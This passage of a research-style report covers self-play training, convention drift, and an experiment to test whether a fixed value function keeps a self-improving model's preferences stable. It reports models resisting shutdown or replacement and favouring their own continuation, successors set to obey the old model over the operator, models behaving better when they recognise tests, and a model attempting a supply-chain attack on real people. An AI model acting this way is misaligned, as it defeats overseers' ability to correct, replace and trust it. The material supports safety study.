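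| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

There is no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so rewarding a program only for winning does little to favor either. Training is more consistent when a choice affects the result. For example, the piece values implied by AlphaZero's forecasts settled close to those human players use.

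Real training may also fall short of best play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned the board game Diplomacy by self-play without human examples. In a two-player version, DORA averaged 87% of the available score over 26 games against top human players, but an opponent trained to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time.

### Two runs that succeed alone and fail together

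When players share a reward, a fixed value function can leave much more open. Suppose two players choose left or right at the same moment and earn a point each if they match:

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Right** | 0 | 1 |

An agent that goes left with probability p and trains with a copy of itself earns

J(p) = p² + (1 − p)²

on average. The slope of this reward is 4p − 2, which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A run that starts at 0.51 therefore climbs to "always left", and one that starts at 0.49 ends at "always right". Both earn the full reward in training, but if they meet, they score 0 every time.

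If half of all runs go left and half go right, two independent runs score 0.5 on average when paired. The argument for zero-sum games does not apply, because "always left" guarantees nothing against a partner who goes right. Game theorists call the choice between stable solutions equilibrium selection. The value function can't determine this choice, because it gives both solutions the same score.

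A training score cannot reveal the problem either. Cross-play can, because it pairs agents from separate training runs.

### Private codes in Hanabi

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured cross-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints, and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum score of 25. For each training method, the researchers trained twelve two-player agents, using four network designs and three seeds.

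| Training method | Paired with itself | Paired with another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

A promotion rule based only on self-play scores would barely distinguish the four methods. But the agents trained by plain self-play had developed private codes. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

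Other-Play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, changes the training objective from J(π₁, π₂) to

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as swapping red and blue. During training, each player sees the colours in a different random arrangement, so a code that depends on a particular colour fails and the players learn not to use it.

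In a simpler game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so agents from two separate runs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Other-Play shuffles the nine identical levers during training, so the tenth is the only one both players can single out. Its agents earn 0.9 in training, compared with 1 for self-play, but they also earn 0.9 with a stranger.

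Other-Play cannot help in the left-or-right game. Suppose each player chooses left with probability p. Half the time the labels agree and the pair scores p² + (1 − p)² on average, and half the time they are swapped and the pair scores 2p(1 − p). These add up to 1, so the overall average is 0.5 whatever p is. Other-Play can find a solution that needs no arbitrary choice if such a solution exists, but when every solution needs an arbitrary choice, that choice has to come from outside the game.

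It also needs someone to list the symmetries in advance, and it doesn't remove every private code. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. The members averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Players lost all three lives, ending the game early, in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The trial was small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

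That self-play agent failed with people even though it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A designer could easily have taken that score as proof that it cooperates well. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether pairing different seeds is a sufficient test, or whether the method must also withstand changes in its implementation.

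More players make coordination harder. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 with copies of themselves (self-play), 17.36 with agents from other training runs (cross-play) and 12.18 with a bot that imitates human play. The gap between self-play and cross-play was much smaller for the paper's own method, which starts from an agent that uses no conventions.

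### Anchoring self-play to human play

Full Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for territory on a map of Europe and need temporary alliances to make progress. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves. An attack often needs a second player's support, and the support order has to match the attack exactly. Several ways of coordinating can be equally good, but the players have to choose the same one.

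DORA's self-play had this problem. With seven equal players, each should average 14.3% of the score. A single DORA playing six copies from another training run got 7.5%, and a single copy from that run playing six DORAs got 3.2%. Against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, DORA got 11.0%. A single SearchBot got only 1.1% against six DORAs, so DORA was far from weak. But each training run had its own conventions, and outsiders did badly against its agents.

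Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, brought in the missing information from human games. Their method, piKL, subtracts a penalty from the reward when a program chooses its moves:

U = reward − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

The anchor τ is a network trained to imitate human players, π is the program's own strategy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the calculation has settled, the program chooses each move a with a probability proportional to

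τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the average reward for the move.

Suppose people attack from the north 90% of the time and from the south 10%, and λ is 0.1. If both attacks earn the same reward, the program also prefers the north by 9 to 1. If the south earns 0.05 more, the odds fall to about 5.5 to 1. If it earns 0.5 more, the program chooses the south about 16 times as often as the north. The program therefore follows the human convention when the rewards are nearly equal, but chooses the higher reward when the difference is large.

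With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as the pure imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it beat search without any penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on prediction. So the penalty did not reduce capability in Diplomacy, where knowing the convention is part of playing well. In the language-model experiments, by contrast, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early.

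Jacob and colleagues also proved that the distance from the anchor is eventually at most D/λ, where D is the highest possible reward. This guarantee is weak in practice. With D = 1 and λ = 0.1, it allows a distance of 10 nats, far more than the 0.37 nats that separated the deceptive candidate from the original in the earlier example. The evidence that piKL stays close to human play therefore comes from measurements of its moves rather than from the theorem.

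In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the penalty throughout self-play, keeping the human anchor fixed and using a range of values for λ. They then ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. The better-ranked version of their program, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and came first of the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. Each program played 50 games, so the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is clear.

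Another program began self-play from the human imitation networks but had no penalty for departing from them, and its moves became less human as training went on. In games among a mix of programs, it scored 15%, against 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. A designer who starts a self-improvement loop from a well-behaved model should expect similar drift in any behavior the objective neither rewards nor penalizes, which is another reason to keep comparing later versions with the original.

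The anchor also copies people's bad habits in Diplomacy, and the penalty makes those habits costly to unlearn.

### Language models that set their own problems

Self-play has since spread to language models. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the self-training method behind some of the models in the misevolution study. The model sets itself coding problems, each involving a program, an input and an output, and has to work out one of the three from the other two.

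For a valid response, the solver earns 1 if the answer is correct. The problem-setter's reward depends on s, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours problems of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a problem solved once gets a reward of 0.875 and one solved four times gets 0.5.

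The method improves capability. It raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points in one model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 in another, although self-play used only coding tasks. The reward is also harder to cheat than a learned reward model, because running the code determines what is correct. But the reward does not depend on whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". This was an observation rather than a safety measurement. The misevolution study later measured safety in models trained this way and found that it fell, though self-play was not necessary for the decline.

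Most follow-up work has studied other questions. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) poses five research questions about Absolute Zero, including whether it teaches new reasoning and whether easier problems would help, but none of them concerns safety or values.

Theory can have the same gap. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, treats AlphaZero and language-model self-play as the same loop, in which a system generates outputs, a verifier scores them and an update follows. Progress is the rate at which a capability score F rises:

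κ = ∇F · v

where v is the direction of the update and ∇F is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If F depends only on the first of two coordinates, the updates (1, 0) and (1, 5) give the same κ, even though the second also moves the system a long way in a direction that F ignores. Chojecki advises developers whose training has stalled to strengthen the verifier. That should make F rise more reliably, but it does not restrain anything F leaves out.

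### What counts as the same system

If so much can change under a fixed value function, it is fair to ask whether the system at the end is still the one that started. The answer depends on what "the same" means. There are at least five candidates:

| Identity as | A later system is the same if | It ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | It has exactly the same parameter values | No copy of those values exists |
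| Running instance | It is the same process, still running in the same context | The process stops |
| Lineage | It belongs to the same model series | The series has no members left |
| Goal | It pursues the same objective | Nothing pursues that objective |
| Preferences | It has the same stable dispositions | Nothing has those dispositions |

The four chess networks all play to win, so they count as one system if we identify systems by their goals. If we identify systems by their weights, there are four, and each became a new system at every training step. If we identify them by their preferences, the networks fall into groups according to how they answer the Ruy Lopez.

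If a self-improving system's identity means its weights, any promotion that retrains the model ends the old system. If identity means lineage, every descendant is the same system, even one with terrible values. Only a definition based on goals or preferences is relevant to the steadiness the designer wants.

### Five self-conceptions in five models

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answer to "what am I?" affects its choices. They separately trained five open models (gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it) to hold each of the five self-conceptions, which made 25 variants.

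The training data for each self-conception was 1,200 questions about identity, with answers. The answers stated what "I" refers to, what counts as the same self, and when that self ends. Another model checked that no answer expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement. The material is still not neutral, because a base model is trained on a great deal of human writing in which people try not to die.

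In the first test, an operator proposed to replace or delete one attribute and asked the model to approve or decline. The alternatives worked equally well, so the task gave no reason to object. Hao and Ho report that the variants were more likely than the untrained models to reject changes to the attribute they identified with. The difference was 45 points for the weights, 52 for the instance, 27 for the lineage, 8 for the goal and 24 for the preferences.

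The paper's appendix lists the rejection rates for each model, and averaging them gives a different picture:

| Proposed change | Untrained models | Variant that identifies with it | Other four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| End the running instance | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Retire the lineage | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

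The reported increases are close to the gaps between the last two columns, so they appear to compare each variant with the other trained variants. Compared with the untrained models, resistance rose clearly for weights, instance and lineage, did not change for goal, and fell slightly for preferences. The untrained averages are unreliable because gpt-oss often declined to answer. It reached a decision in only 9 of 64 responses about replacing its goal.

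So the training mostly changed which attributes the models were willing to give up. Variants that identified with their lineage rejected a new goal only 33% of the time and new preferences 41%, far less often than the untrained models did. But the effect was not always so selective, since variants that identified with their running instance rejected the retirement of their model series 72% of the time, although they were never told in training that they were the series.

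#### Copies and successors

Weights, lineages, goals and preferences can exist in several places at once, so Hao and Ho asked the models about an identical copy of their deployment and then about a successor. The percentages are averages over the five models.

| Self-conception | Says the copy is itself | Accepts replacement by the copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves making a copy of itself | Makes its successor a continuation |
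|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% | 4% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% | 11% |
| Lineage | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% | 48% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% | 44% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% | 43% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% | 10% |

The figures for replacement fit the definitions. A model that identifies with its weights has little reason to object to a shutdown if the same weights keep running elsewhere. The variants that identify with their running process rejected both replacements, either of which would end that process.

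The extra copy served no purpose, because its new environment already had a system that could do the work. Approval still rose in four of the five models, but in Gemma it fell from 69% before training to 12% or less afterwards.

The last column matters most for a self-improving system. In that scenario, the model has built a more capable successor at the operator's request and will soon retire, with a backup kept. It chooses whether the successor should see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the model's instructions ahead of the operator's, or as a separate individual that follows the operator. Untrained models chose a successor that follows the operator 96% of the time. Under the lineage, goal and preference self-conceptions, that fell to between 41% and 46%. Most of the shift was toward continuation, but 8% to 17% of choices put the old model's instructions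 ahead of the operator's.

Hao and Ho describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction. That is too strong, because the scenario leaves the decision to the model, and the continuation option doesn't specify whose instructions the successor will follow. Putting the old model above the operator is more clearly dangerous, and it was much rarer.

In a second scenario, the models set the mix of identity statements in the successor's training data. The trained variants raised the share of statements expressing their own self-conception in 67% to 88% of responses. The instance variants did so in 69%, even though no successor could be the same running process. They may simply have been passing on what they had learned to be true.

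Hao and Ho used a third scenario to try to separate the two explanations. Models chose whether their successor would keep their own attribute or get a different one, and some had been trained to identify with that attribute. Under the lineage, goal and preference self-conceptions, trained models kept their own attribute in 94% to 98% of responses, which Hao and Ho take as evidence that the models were trying to continue themselves. But untrained models kept their preferences just as often, in 98% of responses. Three of the models also configured the successor of an unrelated system, and their trained variants mostly made similar choices to the ones they had made for their own successors. A general tendency to leave settings unchanged would explain much of this.

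All of these were forced choices in short hypothetical scenarios, and no model had tools or access to its own weights. Hao and Ho trained each variant once, from a single random seed, with a light form of fine-tuning, and did not test whether the self-conceptions survive further training. The main differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the same pattern appeared across several models, but they don't show that an agent in charge of a real training run would behave this way.

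#### An identity for a self-improving system

A reward for correct code does not favour any of these self-conceptions as long as the code works. The same value function is therefore compatible with different identities, as it is with different conventions, so a designer who cares which identity the system has must specify it separately. Developers have mostly not done so. According to Hao and Ho, OpenAI's published specification forbids its models from pursuing self-preservation for its own sake without defining the self, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats what the self is as an open question.

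None of the five is an obviously safe choice. The instance variants left the successor to the operator 86% of the time but usually refused to be shut down. The weights variants treated successors similarly but rejected new weights 71% of the time, which would be a problem for a system that improves by retraining. The lineage variants were the most willing to accept new goals and preferences, but also the most likely to turn a successor into a continuation of themselves.

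Hao and Ho installed these identities directly, so their experiment does not show whether a long run of self-play under a fixed value function would move a system from one identity to another.

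## Testing whether a value function alone keeps identity stable

An experiment could follow a model through many promotions under a fixed value function and measure how much its identity changes. The experimenters would first need to define identity. Stable preferences are the most useful definition here, because a designer wants to keep the model's preferences steady.

### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that a loop which promotes candidates only by a fixed value function will make a system much more capable and leave its preferences nearly as they were. Suppose a set of tests scores each value from 0 to 1, as the share of choices in which the system acts on it. The hypothesis then predicts that after 50 rounds:

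- Capability has risen by at least one reference gap, such as the gap between two generations of models.
- The average change in each value, over all runs, is less than 0.2 in either direction.
- In at least 95% of runs, no value has moved by more than 0.2.

The test includes a prediction about individual runs because an average can hide drift. If half the runs become 0.4 more cautious and the other half 0.4 bolder, the average change is zero even though every run's preferences have changed.

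The hypothesis fails if capability rises as predicted but either prediction about values is rejected at the 5% level. If capability doesn't rise, the experiment doesn't test the hypothesis.

A margin of 0.2 is loose because it would let honesty fall from 94% to 74%. A system that passed would still need a much stricter gate before anyone relied on it. The test starts with this margin because a narrower one takes many more runs.

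### Five promotion rules and a control

The value function in the experiment should be exact, or a failure could be blamed on a bad proxy. A simulated software repair firm would do. The experimenters plant the faults themselves, so they know which ones an agent has repaired and which ones it has concealed from the client. The value function could be

U = faults repaired − 2 × faults concealed

The value function covers honesty towards clients, but not how much risk the agent takes, whether it accepts correction, or how it treats people outside the deal. The experiment should measure both the scored and the unscored values, since a fixed function is more likely to keep the values it scores steady.

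In each round, the current version writes training data based on its own work, and six candidates train on different samples of it. Training on self-written data gives drift a fair chance to appear. Quintin Pope, in a research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems, argues that a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data, while changes to architecture or optimiser have so far seemed value-neutral. A loop that only tuned the optimiser might pass the test easily, and a designer would learn little from that result.

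All runs start from the same open model. They fall into five groups, or arms, which differ only in the promotion rule:

| Arm | Rule for each round | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Value function only | Promote the highest U, if it beats the current version | Tests the hypothesis |
| Value function and distance | Promote the highest U minus a penalty on KL divergence from the current version, if it beats the current version's U | Shows whether smaller steps help |
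| Value function and gate | Promote the highest U among candidates whose values stay close to the original's, if it beats the current version | Shows whether testing values directly helps |
| Capability only | Promote the highest share of the client's tests passed, if it beats the current version | Shows what the value function adds to a task score |
| Random | Promote any candidate | Shows drift without selection |

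Equal compute means every arm trains six candidates a round and runs every promotion test on all of them, including tests its own rule doesn't use. The extra scores show how values and capability vary together among the candidates. The agents should see only the score their own rule uses.

Each run in the random arm should also be paired with a run in the value-function arm, and promote only in the rounds when that run did. Otherwise, the random arm might promote in every round while the value-function arm promoted in half of them, which would give the random arm more chances to drift.

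If the random arm drifts a lot, the training process itself is changing the model's values. One likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. The usual remedy is to mix some old training data into the new. Pope cites work at Meta in which 1% of old data preserved nearly all of a model's earlier performance. The same loop could test whether so little old data would also preserve a value.

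The experiment also needs a positive control, a set of runs in which the experimenters introduce a change themselves. Without one, a finding of no drift could mean either that the values held or that the tests missed a change. Partway through ten extra runs, the experimenters replace the current version with a copy fine-tuned to take more risks, by 0.1 in some runs, 0.2 in others and 0.4 in the rest. The people who score the tests don't know which runs these are. If they can't detect a shift of 0.2, no other arm's result counts as evidence of stability.

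A few further runs should reward the installed preference, to confirm that 50 rounds of this loop can move a value at all.

### What to measure

The experiment should measure capability with tests that no promotion rule uses, because otherwise every arm will look best on its own score. Two such tests would be mathematics problems and new repair jobs in an unfamiliar programming language.

The main measure is a value battery, a fixed set of questions and tasks that never influences a promotion, so the promotion gate needs separate questions. The battery should include a neutral option, several contexts, and the memory that a candidate would inherit in use.

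Hao and Ho collected 64 answers per scenario, which leaves a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points. With 400 answers per value, the margin falls to about 5 points, small enough to tell a shift of 0.2 from noise in most cases. The experimenters should also test the original twice to measure the noise.

Each tested version needs to be compared with the original to measure the total change, which determines whether the hypothesis holds, and with its predecessor to show when the change happened. A fall of 0.2 in one round suggests that a particular batch of training data or one odd reward caused it, while ten falls of 0.02 look more like steady selection.

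Cross-play shows whether separate runs have developed private conventions, as the Hanabi agents did. A test could have two final agents from different runs share a repair job, with one writing the code and the other reviewing it, and compare their score with that of two copies of one agent. Each final agent is also worth pairing with the original, because people may want the older version to review its successor's work. A poor cross-play score doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis, since two agents can have the same values and still misinterpret each other's actions.

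Choices about a successor test this more directly. In one of Hao and Ho's scenarios, a second deployment can keep only three of the current one's five attributes: exact weights, accumulated context, archive of earlier checkpoints, long-term objective and stable preferences. Giving this choice to both the original and the final version would show whether the self-improvement loop has changed which attributes the system chooses to preserve.

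These are stated choices, but the repair agents also write real training data for their successors, which the experimenters can read. They might find that later versions add more statements about what the model is, or examples in which the model follows its predecessor rather than the operator.

### Showing that nothing changed

An ordinary significance test checks for a difference between two arms. Failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because the smaller and noisier a study is, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. Suppose an experimenter compares five runs that used the value function alone with five that also had a gate, and the standard deviation within each arm is 0.37. If the true difference is 0.3, the experimenter can still report "no significant difference" about four times in five.

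An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. It starts by assuming that the arms differ by at least 0.2, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. The number of runs this takes in each arm is

n = 2σ² (1.645 + 1.282)² / m² = 2 × 0.37² × 8.56 / 0.2² ≈ 58.6

so 59 runs. Here σ is the standard deviation of the runs in an arm and m is the margin. The 1.645 sets the error level at 5%. The 1.282 gives the test an 80% chance of success if the arms are truly the same, leaving a 10% chance of missing on either side. Showing that one arm's average is close to the original takes only about 30 runs, because the original is a single fixed version whose score repeated testing can pin down.

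The calculation assumes no true difference between the arms. If they differ by 0.1, which is still inside the margin, the test needs about 170 runs per arm. Testing four unrelated values also takes more runs, because with 59 per arm all four would pass only 41% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes 88 runs per arm.

The 0.37 is the scatter of final values in the selection loops that trained two small models on a judge's preferred answers. Those loops used different judges and sources of candidates, so runs under a single rule may scatter less, as the hypothesis requires. If changes were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.37, about 59% of runs would end more than 0.2 from the original. For 95% of runs to stay within that margin, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.1.

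With that amount of scatter, comparing averages would take only a handful of runs, so the prediction about individual runs would determine the size of the experiment. That prediction needs 59 runs, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence. If none of the 59 strays beyond the margin, the experimenters can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such runs would. But even if the true rate is 1%, all 59 runs would stay within the margin only 55% of the time. Allowing one stray run raises the requirement to 93.

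The experiment has five arms of 59 runs each. Each run has 50 rounds with six candidates per round, for a total of 88,500 candidates. If training and testing each candidate takes ten minutes on one GPU, the experiment needs 14,750 GPU-hours. A well-funded university group could do this with a small model, but repeating it with a frontier model would cost far more.

### What a smaller study can show

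| Runs per arm | Difference between arms it can rule out | Share of runs that could still stray if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.34 | 14% |
| 59 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 235 | 0.10 | 1.3% |

The middle column assumes a scatter of 0.37 and 80% power, and the last column uses 95% confidence. With very few runs, the true limits in the middle column are slightly wider, because the scatter is uncertain.

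So a study of ten runs per arm can't establish stability, but it can refute the hypothesis, which takes much less evidence. If no more than 5% of runs stray, the chance of two or more strays among five runs is at most 2.3%. Two clear strays out of five would therefore be enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, provided that repeated testing shows the shifts are real.

Ten runs per arm can also detect a difference of about 0.5 between arms and show in which rounds a value moved. They give a rough first estimate of the scatter. An observed scatter of 0.37 would be compatible with a true scatter of about 0.25 to 0.68, and the required number of runs grows with the square of the scatter. Laboratories that used the same battery and starting model could pool their runs.

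Reducing the scatter between runs may be more efficient than adding runs. Showing equivalence within 0.05 would take 938 runs per arm if the standard deviation is 0.37, but 69 if it is 0.1.

### Short runs, changing judges and leaks

Fifty rounds may be too few. A value that slips by 0.003 a round has lost 0.15 by round 50 and still passes, but it falls outside the margin at round 67. The experimenters should report the slope over the last 20 rounds as well as the total change. Even a flat slope would not guarantee stability in later rounds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and Pope describes feedback loops in which a mild preference shapes the next version's data and grows.

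The judge can also change. The repair firm's value function is a count, which avoids most of the problem, but richer tasks would need a model to score the outcomes. Freezing that model isn't enough, because its choices also depend on which candidates it is given. Scoring the same 200 old answers in every round would show whether the judge itself has changed. The correlation between its scores and each value among the current candidates would show whether it has begun to favour one of those values. If that correlation rises from zero to 0.5 at round 30, the judge's scoring is a likely cause of the drift that follows.

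The battery could also leak into training. An agent that writes its own data may reproduce questions it has seen, or the experimenters may adjust the loop after seeing early scores. A second team could write half of the battery and keep it sealed until every run has ended. If values seem to have moved by 0.05 on the open half and 0.25 on the sealed half, the open half has leaked, and only the sealed half is a valid test of the hypothesis.

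Words can also change meaning over many rounds of self-training, which Pope calls semantic drift. A later version might still endorse "telling the client about every fault" but no longer count small ones as faults. So the battery should rely mainly on what agents do in tasks with planted faults, and less on what they say they value.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. According to a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's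 *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one pre-release test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same whether or not it is a test. Anthropic's audits looked inside the model for signs that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. They found these signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

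*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. If that holds generally, a set of value tests makes systems look better than they are.

In a self-improvement experiment the error would also grow from round to round. Suppose the original answers honestly 90% of the time, whether or not it suspects a test. After 50 rounds, its successor recognises 80% of the battery's questions as tests and answers 95% of those honestly, but only 50% of the others. Its battery score is

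0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86

The battery shows honesty falling by 0.04, well within the margin, but in ordinary use, where little looks like a test, it has fallen by 0.40. Recognising tests depends partly on capability, so the arms that improve most would get the most inflated scores. The random arm, which has no reason to become more capable, would get the least inflated ones, and this bias favours the hypothesis. Apollo Research (2026) also expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have noticed a test, so scores from later rounds would be the hardest to correct.

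It is better to give every version the same choices in two forms, one that looks like a test and one buried in a long, ordinary job. The difference between the two scores measures how much the version's behaviour depends on being tested, and the hypothesis then has to hold for the ordinary jobs. Discarding the answers in which a model mentions a test is not enough. If 96% of answers mention one, a battery of 400 questions would leave 16, and the model may have recognised some of those as tests without saying so.

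Experimenters can check beforehand whether those jobs look ordinary to the model. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts, and they correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests. An ordinary job that a probe classifies as a test needs rewriting. Experimenters would need to retrain the probes as the loop continues, because later versions of the model may represent the distinction differently.

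The positive control should also include a harder case, a version trained to give up a value only when nothing suggests it is being tested. If the battery detects no change in this version, it could miss the same kind of drift in every other arm.

Bad behaviour is still evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that other people rely on) against real people unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the situation. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour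 as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Losing a value in an obvious test should therefore count against the experiment's hypothesis, although keeping it there would be much weaker evidence in the hypothesis's favour.

Outside reviewers face the same difficulty with finished models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal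 report and did not run new tests on the models. Anthropic concedes in its report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR's reassurance rests mainly on limited capability, which a successful self-improvement loop would raise. The conclusion that values held steady would then depend almost entirely on the methods for detecting changes, so the experiment has to plant changes in values and show that its methods find them.

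### Reading the results

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The battery misses the planted changes | No arm can show stability. Improve the battery and repeat the tests. |
| Capability does not rise in the value-function arm | The hypothesis remains untested. |
| The confidence interval crosses the 0.2 margin | Undecided. Add runs or reduce the scatter. |
| With the value function alone, capability rises, every average stays within 0.2 and at most 5% of runs stray, in ordinary jobs as well as obvious tests | The hypothesis holds for this model, these values and 50 rounds. |
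| The same, but the capability-only arm is just as steady | Preferences held, but the value function may not be the reason. Try a task that rewards bad behaviour more strongly. |
| Honesty towards clients holds, but risk-taking or acceptance of correction moves beyond the margin | Refuted. The value function protects what it scores and leaves other preferences free. |
| Averages hold, but many runs stray in different directions | Refuted. Each run becomes a different system, and the average hides it. |
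| The value-function and random arms drift equally | Refuted, and selection is probably not the cause. Change the training process before adding terms to the objective. |
| The value-function arm drifts, the random arm does not, and the gated arm holds | Refuted. Selection moves values, and a gate can stop it at this scale. |
| Only the arm with a distance penalty holds | Refuted. If its capability rose as much as the others', smaller steps help. If not, it may simply have changed less. |
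| Values hold in obvious tests but fall in ordinary jobs | Refuted. The system has learned when to show its old preferences. |
| The battery is steady, but agents from different runs work together badly | Conventions have diverged. Preferences may have held, or the battery may have missed a difference. |
| The battery is steady, but later versions write successors that favour the old model over the operator | Refuted if the original did not do this. A preference that matters for later correction has changed, and the battery missed it. |
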